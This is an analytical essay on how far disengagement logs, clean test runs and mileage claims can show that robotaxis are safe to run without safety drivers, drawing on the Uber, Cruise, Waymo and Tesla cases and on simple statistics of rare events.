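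Suppose a vehicle makes one dangerous error every 20,000 miles, and each error would cause a crash if nobody intervened. The safety driver catches 98 per cent of them. In a million miles the vehicle makes 50 errors, the driver catches 49 and the remaining one causes a crash. Human drivers average one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so the supervised vehicle appears nearly twice as safe. Without the safety driver, it would crash once every 20,000 miles, about 26 times as often as human drivers.

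The 49 takeovers would appear in a disengagement log and reveal the problem. A run with no takeovers is therefore better evidence than a run with no crashes. With such a run, the company can reasonably defend the fourth premise by arguing that removing a safety driver who never did anything should make no difference.

That is true of the 5,000 trips already driven, but the safety driver also protected against errors that had not happened yet. At 95 per cent confidence, the clean run is still consistent with a rate as high as one dangerous error per 8,333 miles. If the true rate is that high, a vehicle will crash once every 417,000 miles with a safety driver who catches 98 per cent of errors, and once every 8,333 miles without one. Removing the driver doesn't change what the company knows about its vehicle, but if it has misjudged the vehicle, there will be 50 times as many crashes.

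### Watching for errors that rarely come

The 98 per cent may not hold, because attention declines as interventions become rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews the research on people who monitor automated systems. Psychologists have found the same lapse, which they call automation complacency, in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation. People are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, so they tend to watch it less closely as it improves.

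Suppose engineers reduce a vehicle's dangerous errors from 100 to 20 per million miles. The safety driver has less to do and now catches 90 per cent of them instead of 98. Takeovers fall from 98 to 18 per million miles, but crashes stay at two. If the driver's attention then declines further and the driver catches only half of the errors, takeovers fall again, from 18 to 10, while crashes rise from two to ten. The company's takeover figures look better although the vehicle hasn't changed. In a test of 25,000 miles, the company would probably see no crashes, even at the higher rate.

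Even a driver who notices an error may have little time left. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary motorists using driver assistance that steers and controls speed under their supervision. They collected 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers, each clip showing the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. After they removed planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, 6,206 takeovers remained. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took control.

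Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of those 2,031 cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. Some of this is unavoidable because a car needs time to slow down, and a trained safety driver may react sooner than a commuter. But a takeover can come too late to prevent a crash, so safety drivers can correct a smaller share of errors than they notice.

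### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a regular test route.

According to the NTSB, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the safety driver take control. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's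 own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time.

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, ten times as many trips as the invented company has completed. On the first lap that evening, the safety driver looked down for 26.5 seconds straight while passing the place where the crash later happened. At 45 mph, the vehicle would have covered a third of a mile in that time. Nothing happened, so in a disengagement log that stretch would look the same as one she had watched carefully.

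The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test vehicles, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the in-car cameras. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the investigators misplaced the blame, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine laps. The NTSB's own review of the research supports his point about vigilance, concluding that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures. On either view, Uber could not assume that a driver in the seat was paying attention.

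When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. A company with records from such a system could show that its safety drivers were watching the road during the 5,000 trips.

### Abilities that the test hardly touches

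In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function had misread a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location, and the automated system shut down. The vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. It crashed because its driving software had switched off with nothing ready to take over, not because it had misjudged the traffic.

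Where the vehicle stops also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He thinks a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for remote assistance by pausing in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not.

After a collision, the vehicle has to detect that it has hit something and allow for the possibility that a person is underneath before it moves again. A Cruise robotaxi failed to do this in October 2023, when it stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then dragged her 20 feet. Trips without a crash don't test this ability, and if a crash had happened during testing, the safety driver would have got out to look.

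Police officers and firefighters can talk to a safety driver, who will follow hand signals or reverse out of a closed street. Without a driver, the company needs another way to receive such instructions. A 2024 California law requires an emergency phone line and lets officials send companies electronic messages directing their vehicles to avoid an area. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, citing Fast Company magazine's review of city records, reports that police in Austin, Texas, have seen Waymo vehicles enter streets they had closed and fail to recognise funeral processions. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it calls for support.

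A vehicle can also block the road when its software cannot handle a situation. A safety driver will usually move it within seconds, but in January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority told the state that driverless vehicles had obstructed lanes for between a few minutes and several hours. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo.

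### Help from a distance

After the safety driver leaves, companies still intervene, but through remote assistance, which doesn't count as a disengagement. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes how Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that vehicles send in ambiguous situations. If a safety driver used to steer around a badly parked lorry and a remote assistant now confirms that the vehicle may pass it, the vehicle needs help as often as before, but the log no longer contains any takeovers. California's new count of immobilised vehicles also excludes cars that get moving again after remote advice alone.

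Waymo told a state regulator in a filing that, unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can always tell whether the vehicle needed the remote help it received. It is similarly hard to tell whether a safety driver needed to take over, because many takeovers are precautionary. But outsiders could at least count takeovers, whereas Waymo has declined to disclose even how many remote operators it has per vehicle.

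The ratio of vehicles to remote assistants matters because a safety driver looks after one vehicle, while a remote assistant serves many. Suppose a fleet of 800 vehicles has ten assistants. Each vehicle normally asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet would make 400 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four assistants busy.

Suppose something unusual makes every vehicle request help after every five minutes of driving. Ten assistants can answer at most 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 800 vehicles gets an answer only once every 40 minutes and stands still for 35 of them. A test with ten vehicles would not have exposed the problem, because each vehicle would have had its own assistant.

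### Which software drove the miles

Developers update their software while they collect test miles, so a long run usually includes several versions. If the company used five versions for 1,000 trips each, the current one has driven only 5,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous errors is then one per 1,667 miles, compared with one per 8,333 miles for the whole run.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that any change to the code invalidates statistical evidence from past miles. Those miles were driven with a different program, and a change that looks harmless may have large effects. For example, Pony.ai's vehicle shut down because of a rounding discrepancy.

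The opposing view is that engineers can carry much of the evidence forward. They run regression tests to check that the new version handles recorded and simulated situations that earlier versions handled correctly. They also analyse which functions a change could affect. If they have changed only the screen that greets passengers, and it has no connection to the brakes, the old miles are still good evidence about braking. The strict rule also gives a company a reason to postpone a repair, because it would lose all its miles with the next update.

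Miles driven before a software update can't reveal a fault that the update introduced. Suppose the company updates its software after 24,000 of its 25,000 miles, and the update adds a fault that causes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles on average. The last 1,000 miles have an 82 per cent chance of passing without a dangerous error. The company then has to find the fault through regression tests, which cover only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined.

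Machine learning makes it harder to analyse the effects of a software change. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other objects because nobody can write exact rules for the task. Without such rules, engineers have nothing precise to check the new version against, and existing tools for mathematical proof can't handle such large networks. Retraining a network to recognise wheelchairs better may change how it recognises bicycles, and engineers can't rule this out by reading the code.

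Jackson and colleagues propose a design that would keep more of the evidence valid when the software is updated. The main software can be as complex as necessary, but before each action it must submit sensor readings showing that the action is safe. To continue straight ahead, for example, it submits laser measurements dense enough to rule out an obstacle in its path. A small, separate monitor checks the readings and blocks the action if they are insufficient. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can prove that it works, and they don't need to repeat the proof when they update the rest of the software. The researchers demonstrated the idea for laser sensors on a model of limited scope, including a race car, which is very different from a robotaxi in city traffic.

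Zhao and colleagues see a similar role for simple safety subsystems. If these subsystems largely determine how often the vehicle crashes, its crash rate might stay roughly constant as the driving software changes, and adding up miles across versions would be a fair first approximation. The researchers caution that new driving software also makes new kinds of mistakes, which the subsystems may be worse at catching.

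The strict view is therefore right about new faults but discards too much information about old ones. After an update, the company may keep its 25,000 miles as evidence only to the extent that it can show the update broke nothing, and it can't show that with the trip log.

### More vehicles

A larger fleet will have more failures even if the failure rate per mile stays the same. A fault that causes one dangerous error per 5 million miles had a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in the company's 5,000-trip test. Waymo now has more than 4,000 vehicles and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo. A service of that size would complete 5,000 trips in less than two hours. At five miles per trip, the fault would cause a dangerous error about once every two weeks on average.

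For faults that affect one vehicle at a time, a larger fleet doesn't increase the risk to any one passenger, and it prevents more crashes if it drives better than people do. But vehicles in a fleet share software, streets, a mobile network, remote assistants and retrieval crews, so one problem can stop many of them at once. One crew can deal with 60 cars that break down on 60 different evenings, but the same cars may trap a fire truck if they all stop on one evening.

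Regulators may also have to act against a whole fleet at once. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on all of the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported. Waymo connected the order with recent encounters with construction zones on just one of those freeways, Highway 101.

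### The San Francisco power cut

The clearest example of a shared failure came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a vehicle sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited at intersections, and some stopped in the middle of them with their hazard lights on.

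During San Francisco's power outages, Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had named were clear. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the messages. GSMinfo adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

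After a public hearing in March 2026, the city's transport authority, SFCTA, published *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles, since The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages and Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet at a little over 800. Somebody had to retrieve a vehicle by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

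Waymo told state regulators in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city identified three vehicles, so the description is accurate, but a 40-minute wait for an ambulance is long.

This could have happened even if every vehicle drove well. In a small test, a vehicle at a single dark traffic signal would have sent a confirmation request, received an answer and driven on, and the company would have logged another trip without a disengagement. Soon after the event, Smith suspected that Waymo lacked a good system for ranking and assigning requests when they exceeded its capacity. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order.

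Waymo then updated the whole fleet, giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they would cross intersections with dark traffic signals more decisively. It promised better emergency procedures and revised training for first responders. At the March hearing, it told the city's supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond, so nobody outside the company can work out whether the next surge of requests would overwhelm its staff again.

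On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in San Francisco again, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked the road for hours. This doesn't mean that the December update failed, because traffic lights were not the problem in July. The holiday traffic exposed a different way for many vehicles to stop together from the one Waymo had repaired.

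Koopman and Cummings want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters analysis that LexisNexis (2025) republished. Koopman worries that an earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network at the same time, leaving the vehicles unable to ask remote staff for help.

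## Whether published records have predicted safe driverless service

Disengagement counts can be a useful rule of thumb even if the argument for relying on them has weak premises. If companies with few disengagements had usually gone on to run safe driverless services, and companies with many had not, an investor could rely on the count without knowing why it works. California published the counts for a decade, and several of the companies have since removed their safety drivers, so there is some evidence on whether the rule holds.

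### The Californian results

In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, as Claims Journal reported. Among other large test programs, Zoox averaged about 1,600 and Apple about 118. Anyone using these averages to predict which companies would succeed would have chosen Waymo and Cruise. The next year's reports would have seemed to confirm that choice, because both companies more than doubled their figures.

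The table shows miles per disengagement for six companies, with the number of disengagements and the test miles in brackets. The 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), which compiled them from the companies' filings. The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and cover only miles with a safety driver. The 2025 figures are the tally in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. An empty cell does not mean a company had no disengagements.

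| Company | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 29,945 (21 in 628,839) | 17,311 (212 in 3,669,962) | 19,234 (174 in 3,346,709) | Leads the US in paid driverless rides |
| Cruise | 28,520 (27 in 770,049) | None in 583,624 | | Lost its driverless permits in October 2023 and later closed its robotaxi service |
| Pony.ai | 10,738 (21 in 225,496) | | | Lost its permit after a crash in October 2021 |
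| Nuro | 5,034 (11 in 55,370) | | 646 (244 in 157,561) | Began testing robotaxis without safety drivers in November 2026 |
| Zoox | 1,627 (63 in 102,521) | 177,602 (4 in 710,409) | 60,682 (20 in 1,213,646) | Was testing without safety drivers by 2023 |
| Apple | 145 (130 in 18,805) | 142 (3,194 in 452,744) | | Had no permit for driverless testing in early 2024 |

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) repeated the department's warning against comparing companies, and in February 2026 the department attached a similar warning to the last set of reports. The warning also applies to this table, but the rule of thumb depends on such comparisons, so making them is the only way to test it.

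Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates differed by only 5 per cent in 2020. That difference is well within chance, because the companies recorded 21 and 27 disengagements. Within three years, Waymo was expanding its driverless service and Cruise had lost the right to run one, so an investor could not have used the 2020 figures to predict which company would succeed.

Pony.ai had the fourth-best disengagement figure of the 29 companies in Crowe's table, two-thirds better than its 2019 figure. According to the California State Assembly, the state revoked the company's permit after its crash in October 2021, let it test again by late 2022 only with a safety driver, and later suspended it a second time. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

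Waymo's figures are just as hard to interpret. Its distance per disengagement fell by more than a third between 2020 and 2025, while its driverless service grew greatly. In 2023 Zoox's distance per disengagement was ten times Waymo's, but Zoox drove 11,263 driverless test miles in California that year against Waymo's 1.19 million. The Robot Report notes that Waymo had the larger and more varied service area. According to Crowe, Waymo dismissed the measure after the 2020 results, saying that it tested different vehicles and software for different purposes, so one year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

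### What happened to Cruise

In 2023 Cruise reported 583,624 miles with safety drivers and no disengagements. (The Robot Report describes these as miles without a safety driver, but the DMV's driverless total is too small to include them.) That is 23 times the distance of the invented company's 5,000 trips. At its 2020 rate, Cruise would have had about 20 disengagements over its 2023 miles, so either its software had improved a great deal or it had changed what it reported. The Robot Report could not explain why Cruise reported no disengagements.

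By then Cruise already had a driverless service. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and began charging them in June 2022, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, allowed Cruise to operate around the clock. Residents and city agencies had complained about blocked traffic and delays to emergency crews, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports.

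Within days of the approval, Cruise's vehicles blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that dates the DMV's request to 18 August, eight days after the approval.

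On 2 October, at about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle in the next lane, and the Nissan driver fled. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise vehicle braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

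Cruise reported in a post that engineers at the consultancy Exponent had traced the second movement to a misclassification. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, but it registered the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the vehicle didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that pulling over was a safety feature, meant to get a vehicle out of danger after something had gone wrong.

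Cruise said this was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its vehicles had injured a pedestrian. Trips without such a collision could not have revealed the fault.

Cruise's conduct afterward did the company at least as much damage. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. The DMV says that the video it saw that day ended at the vehicle's first stop and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the Cruise vehicle hit the woman, and Cruise did not correct its public account after its managers learned what happened next.

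Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had played, or tried to play, the full video for regulators. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, because the company expected officials to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. However, Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, which interviewed no regulators and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen.

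Cruise later admitted more than the investigation had found. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its written report to NHTSA. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, the report described the crash but left out the dragging, and NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report that Koopman lists.

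On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It gave two main reasons: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the company could still test with a safety driver, but Cruise stopped driving nationwide. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and it now uses the technology for driver assistance in private cars.

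Cruise's excellent disengagement figures did not predict the blocked fire crews, the dragging or the false report. A defender of the rule of thumb could object, with some justification, that a human driver caused the crash and that Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been candid. One crash can't show that Cruise's vehicles crashed more often than human drivers. But the DMV also judged the vehicles themselves unsafe, and six weeks before the crash it had asked Cruise to take half of them off the road.

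### What Waymo's success adds

Waymo is the best example for the rule. It averaged 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016, and by 2020 that average had improved for six years in a row. By August 2026 its vehicles had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, and they have crashed less often than human drivers on comparable roads.

Disengagement counts also showed that some companies were plainly not ready. Apple reported a disengagement about every 140 miles in both 2020 and 2023, and it did not begin driverless testing in those years. Even Zoox fits the rule reasonably well if we use its latest record. It drove about 37 times as many miles per disengagement in 2025 as in 2020, and it began driving without safety drivers between those years.

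Nuro fits this pattern less easily. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog called the plan to put its technology into Uber's robotaxis frightening. Nuro still removed the safety drivers from its robotaxis in November 2026. The 2025 figure may not reflect how those robotaxis perform, because the reporting year ended in November 2025 and their supervised testing began in December. Nuro's case will be informative once its vehicles have driven enough without safety drivers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

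These cases are too few to show how well a good record predicts success. Only two companies in the table had a leading record in 2020 and later ran a large driverless service in California, and one of them failed. With one success in two attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

The companies also differed in more than their disengagement rates. Waymo had been testing for longer, and more experience and better engineering may lead to both fewer disengagements and a safer service. If so, a competitor that lowered its disengagement count in some other way would not make its service safer by doing so.

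Another difficulty is that companies with poor records, such as Apple, usually kept their safety drivers, so nobody knows how safely their vehicles would have driven without them. Similarly, a university that admits only applicants who pass its entrance exam can't learn from its graduates' careers how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Choosing the run afterward

Annual reports cover fixed dates, but in its own announcements a company can choose the period after seeing the results. According to Crowe, Cruise wrote in February 2021 that it had averaged 28,520 miles per reportable disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, with no reportable disengagements in the final three months. In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, had called it "a myth" that disengagements are a meaningful sign of readiness for commercial deployment.

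Cruise's software may well have improved during 2020, and the company published the full-year figure alongside the more flattering ones. But its quarter without disengagements is weaker evidence than it seems. If Cruise drove a quarter of its annual miles in those months, it drove about 190,000 miles without a disengagement. By the 3/n rule, that shows only that the rate was probably below one disengagement per 64,000 miles, which is hardly better than the average Cruise had already given for the half-year.

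Deciding when to stop counting while watching the results come in is called optional stopping. Suppose a company averages two disengagements a month and isn't improving. The chance of no disengagements in any given month is about 14 per cent, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 82 per cent. If the company waits for that month and then announces it, readers will mistake luck for progress.

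Restarting the count after each failure has a similar effect, because any vehicle will eventually reach the target. A company can also run many tests and publish only the best, or publish a test so small that a failure was unlikely. According to Claims Journal, the only autonomous driving Tesla reported on California's public roads in 2019 was one 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters. The trip had no disengagements, so Tesla would have ranked above Waymo in a table of disengagement rates.

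Even if nobody falsifies a log, readers may learn little about the vehicle from the published run, because they don't see the other runs it was picked from.

### How long the best run should be

The longest clean run in a large log will be far longer than the average one. Suppose a fleet drives N miles in total, and a human intervenes once every m miles on average, at random. The interventions divide the log into about N/m stretches. The chance that a particular stretch is longer than x miles is e^(−x/m), so the expected number of stretches longer than x is

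(N/m) × e^(−x/m)

This number drops to one when x is m × ln(N/m), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average length of the longest stretch, L, is slightly greater:

L ≈ m × [ln(N/m) + 0.577]

If a fleet averages one intervention every 1,000 miles over 100 million miles, its log will contain about 100,000 stretches between interventions. The longest will be about 12,000 miles, roughly what an average American motorist drives in a year, with a 90% chance of being between 10,400 and 14,500 miles. But the same system would need 12 interventions on average during a randomly chosen 12,000-mile drive.

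The longest run also gets longer as the fleet grows and drives more miles. In this example, each tenfold increase in total miles adds about 2,300 miles to the record, even if the software doesn't improve. Better software also lengthens the record, and a system that needed half as many interventions would have a longest run of about 23,000 miles. But nobody can estimate a system's quality from its longest run without knowing the total distance. A 12,000-mile run without an intervention suggests one intervention per 1,000 miles if it is the longest in 100 million miles, but one per 2,900 miles if it is the longest in 100,000.

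The formula treats the fleet's miles as one continuous log, but a run without interventions cannot continue from one owner's car to the next. If about 8,300 owners each drive 12,000 miles, the longest run is likely to be a little over 10,000 miles. Real interventions also cluster in difficult places, which can make some runs longer than the formula predicts.

### Journeys by Tesla owners

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. Crowe notes that Tesla did not have to include the system in California's disengagement reports because it counts as Level 2. The public therefore has no official count of how often owners intervene. Some owners publicize long trips because they never had to intervene during them.

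If a car needs one intervention per 1,000 miles on average, an owner has about a 6 per cent chance of driving 2,800 miles, about the width of the United States, without intervening. If 50 owners tried, about three would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 96 per cent. Owners who succeeded would probably be more likely to report their drives than those who had to intervene.

Owners' reports of successful journeys may be accurate, and they show that the system can drive a long way without help, which earlier driver assistance could not do. Estimating how often it needs help requires counting the unsuccessful journeys as well.

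Owners also choose the route, the weather and what counts as an intervention. Some might not count pressing the accelerator when the car is slow to proceed, or taking over to find a better parking space. Long trips usually include many motorway miles, with fewer pedestrians and junctions than a city taxi encounters. An owner who has gone 2,000 miles without a disengagement has the same reason to delay taking over as a safety driver whose employer wants good figures, but lacks that driver's training.

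Announcing a journey in advance and publishing every attempt would remove the selection bias. Even then, one crossing without an intervention would show only that the system probably requires intervention less than once every 930 miles, by the 3/n rule. A complete log from all owners, with each intervention classified by cause, would be much more informative than any single drive.

### Tesla's driverless miles

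Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. It has since removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and in 2026 it began publicizing the distance its vehicles had driven without monitors.

A driverless mile without an incident is different evidence from a supervised mile without a takeover, because nobody is in the vehicle to correct an error that could cause a crash. The company doesn't have to assume that a safety driver would have taken over whenever the vehicle made a mistake, or that the vehicle will drive as well without a safety driver. The company still has to show that it drove enough miles in representative conditions and counted every incident.

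On 22 July 2026 Tesla told investors that its vehicles had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Teslarati, a site that covers the company favourably, reported no notable incidents "caused by the vehicles themselves" (*Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, 2026). Neither account defines "notable". Under Teslarati's wording, Tesla could leave out minor collisions, crashes that it blames on other drivers, and vehicles that block the road without hitting anything.

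Even if Tesla meant every crash serious enough for a police report, 380,000 miles without one is consistent with good driving but short enough that an average human driver would often match it. At the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles, an average driver would have a 49 per cent chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. For crashes with a reported injury, the chance would be 75 per cent.

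Six weeks later, on 3 September, Tesla announced that the total had reached one million miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) also reported the figure. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, presented it as evidence of safety. Distance alone can't show that the service is safe, because a fleet with any crash rate will reach a million miles if the company keeps it on the road.

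Tesla did not break down the million miles by city. At the time, its paid service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., so those trips did not include the hours after midnight, when human crash rates are highest. In December, highway driving in Austin was still "coming soon", according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

On 2 December Tesla claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, a change from its earlier term, "unsupervised". Kothari found it unclear in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether the total included rides with a safety monitor or tests before the paid service began. If it did, the total can't be compared with the million miles in September or with Waymo's driverless total.

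Ten million driverless miles would be possible. The unsupervised total grew by about 17 per cent a week between the July and September announcements, and at that pace it would have reached about 7.6 million miles by 2 December. Tesla had also expanded, to more than 1,300 vehicles by one crowd-sourced count. But without a definition of which miles were counted, it is only a plausible guess that all ten million were driverless, and Kothari's account of the announcement includes no crash figures.

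Federal crash reports offer an outside check, at least for the earlier period. According to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Tesla reported nine crashes to NHTSA between July and November 2025, over roughly 500,000 miles. That is about one per 55,000 miles, even though a safety monitor rode in every vehicle. Jacobs compares this rate with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for crashes not reported to police.

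The comparison has weaknesses. The nine crashes include one with an animal and one in a parking lot, and Tesla redacted its reports so heavily that outsiders often can't tell what happened or who was at fault. The mileage is also approximate, but it would have to be 3.6 times as high, or 1.8 million miles, to bring Tesla's crash rate down to the adjusted human figure. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for nine crashes in 500,000 miles runs from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 121,000.

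At that rate, the vehicles would have crashed about seven times in the 380,000 unsupervised miles. Tesla's software may have improved enough to avoid these crashes, or some may have happened that the company didn't consider notable. Tesla could resolve this by publishing unredacted crash reports and the miles driven in each city and month, listing miles with and without a safety monitor separately.

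## What evidence would support deployment

Crash reports and mileage let outsiders judge a driverless service once it is running. The company with the 5,000 trips has no driverless miles yet and must decide whether to run its first vehicle without a safety driver. Its trips help with that decision, but it also needs evidence about errors that the safety drivers missed, situations too rare to have come up, the vehicle's ability to stop safely by itself, and the staff who would support it remotely.

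### A claim that the trips can support

Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case. They start with a broad claim, such as "the vehicle can carry passengers without unreasonable risk", and divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check. For each claim, they write the argument that connects it to the evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the claim even if all the evidence were genuine. The table shows a small part of a safety case that uses the 5,000 trips.

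| Element | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On trips that passengers order in the tested area, the current software makes fewer than one error per 8,333 miles that an attentive safety driver would interrupt. |
| Argument | If such errors were more frequent, fewer than one run in twenty of this length would be free of takeovers. |
| Evidence | Complete logs and video of the 5,000 trips, the drivers' instructions and the rule for recording takeovers |
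| Possible defeater | The safety drivers were inattentive or had learned to wait before taking over. |
| Response | Cabin cameras show where the drivers were looking, and independent reviewers search the video for errors that nobody interrupted. |

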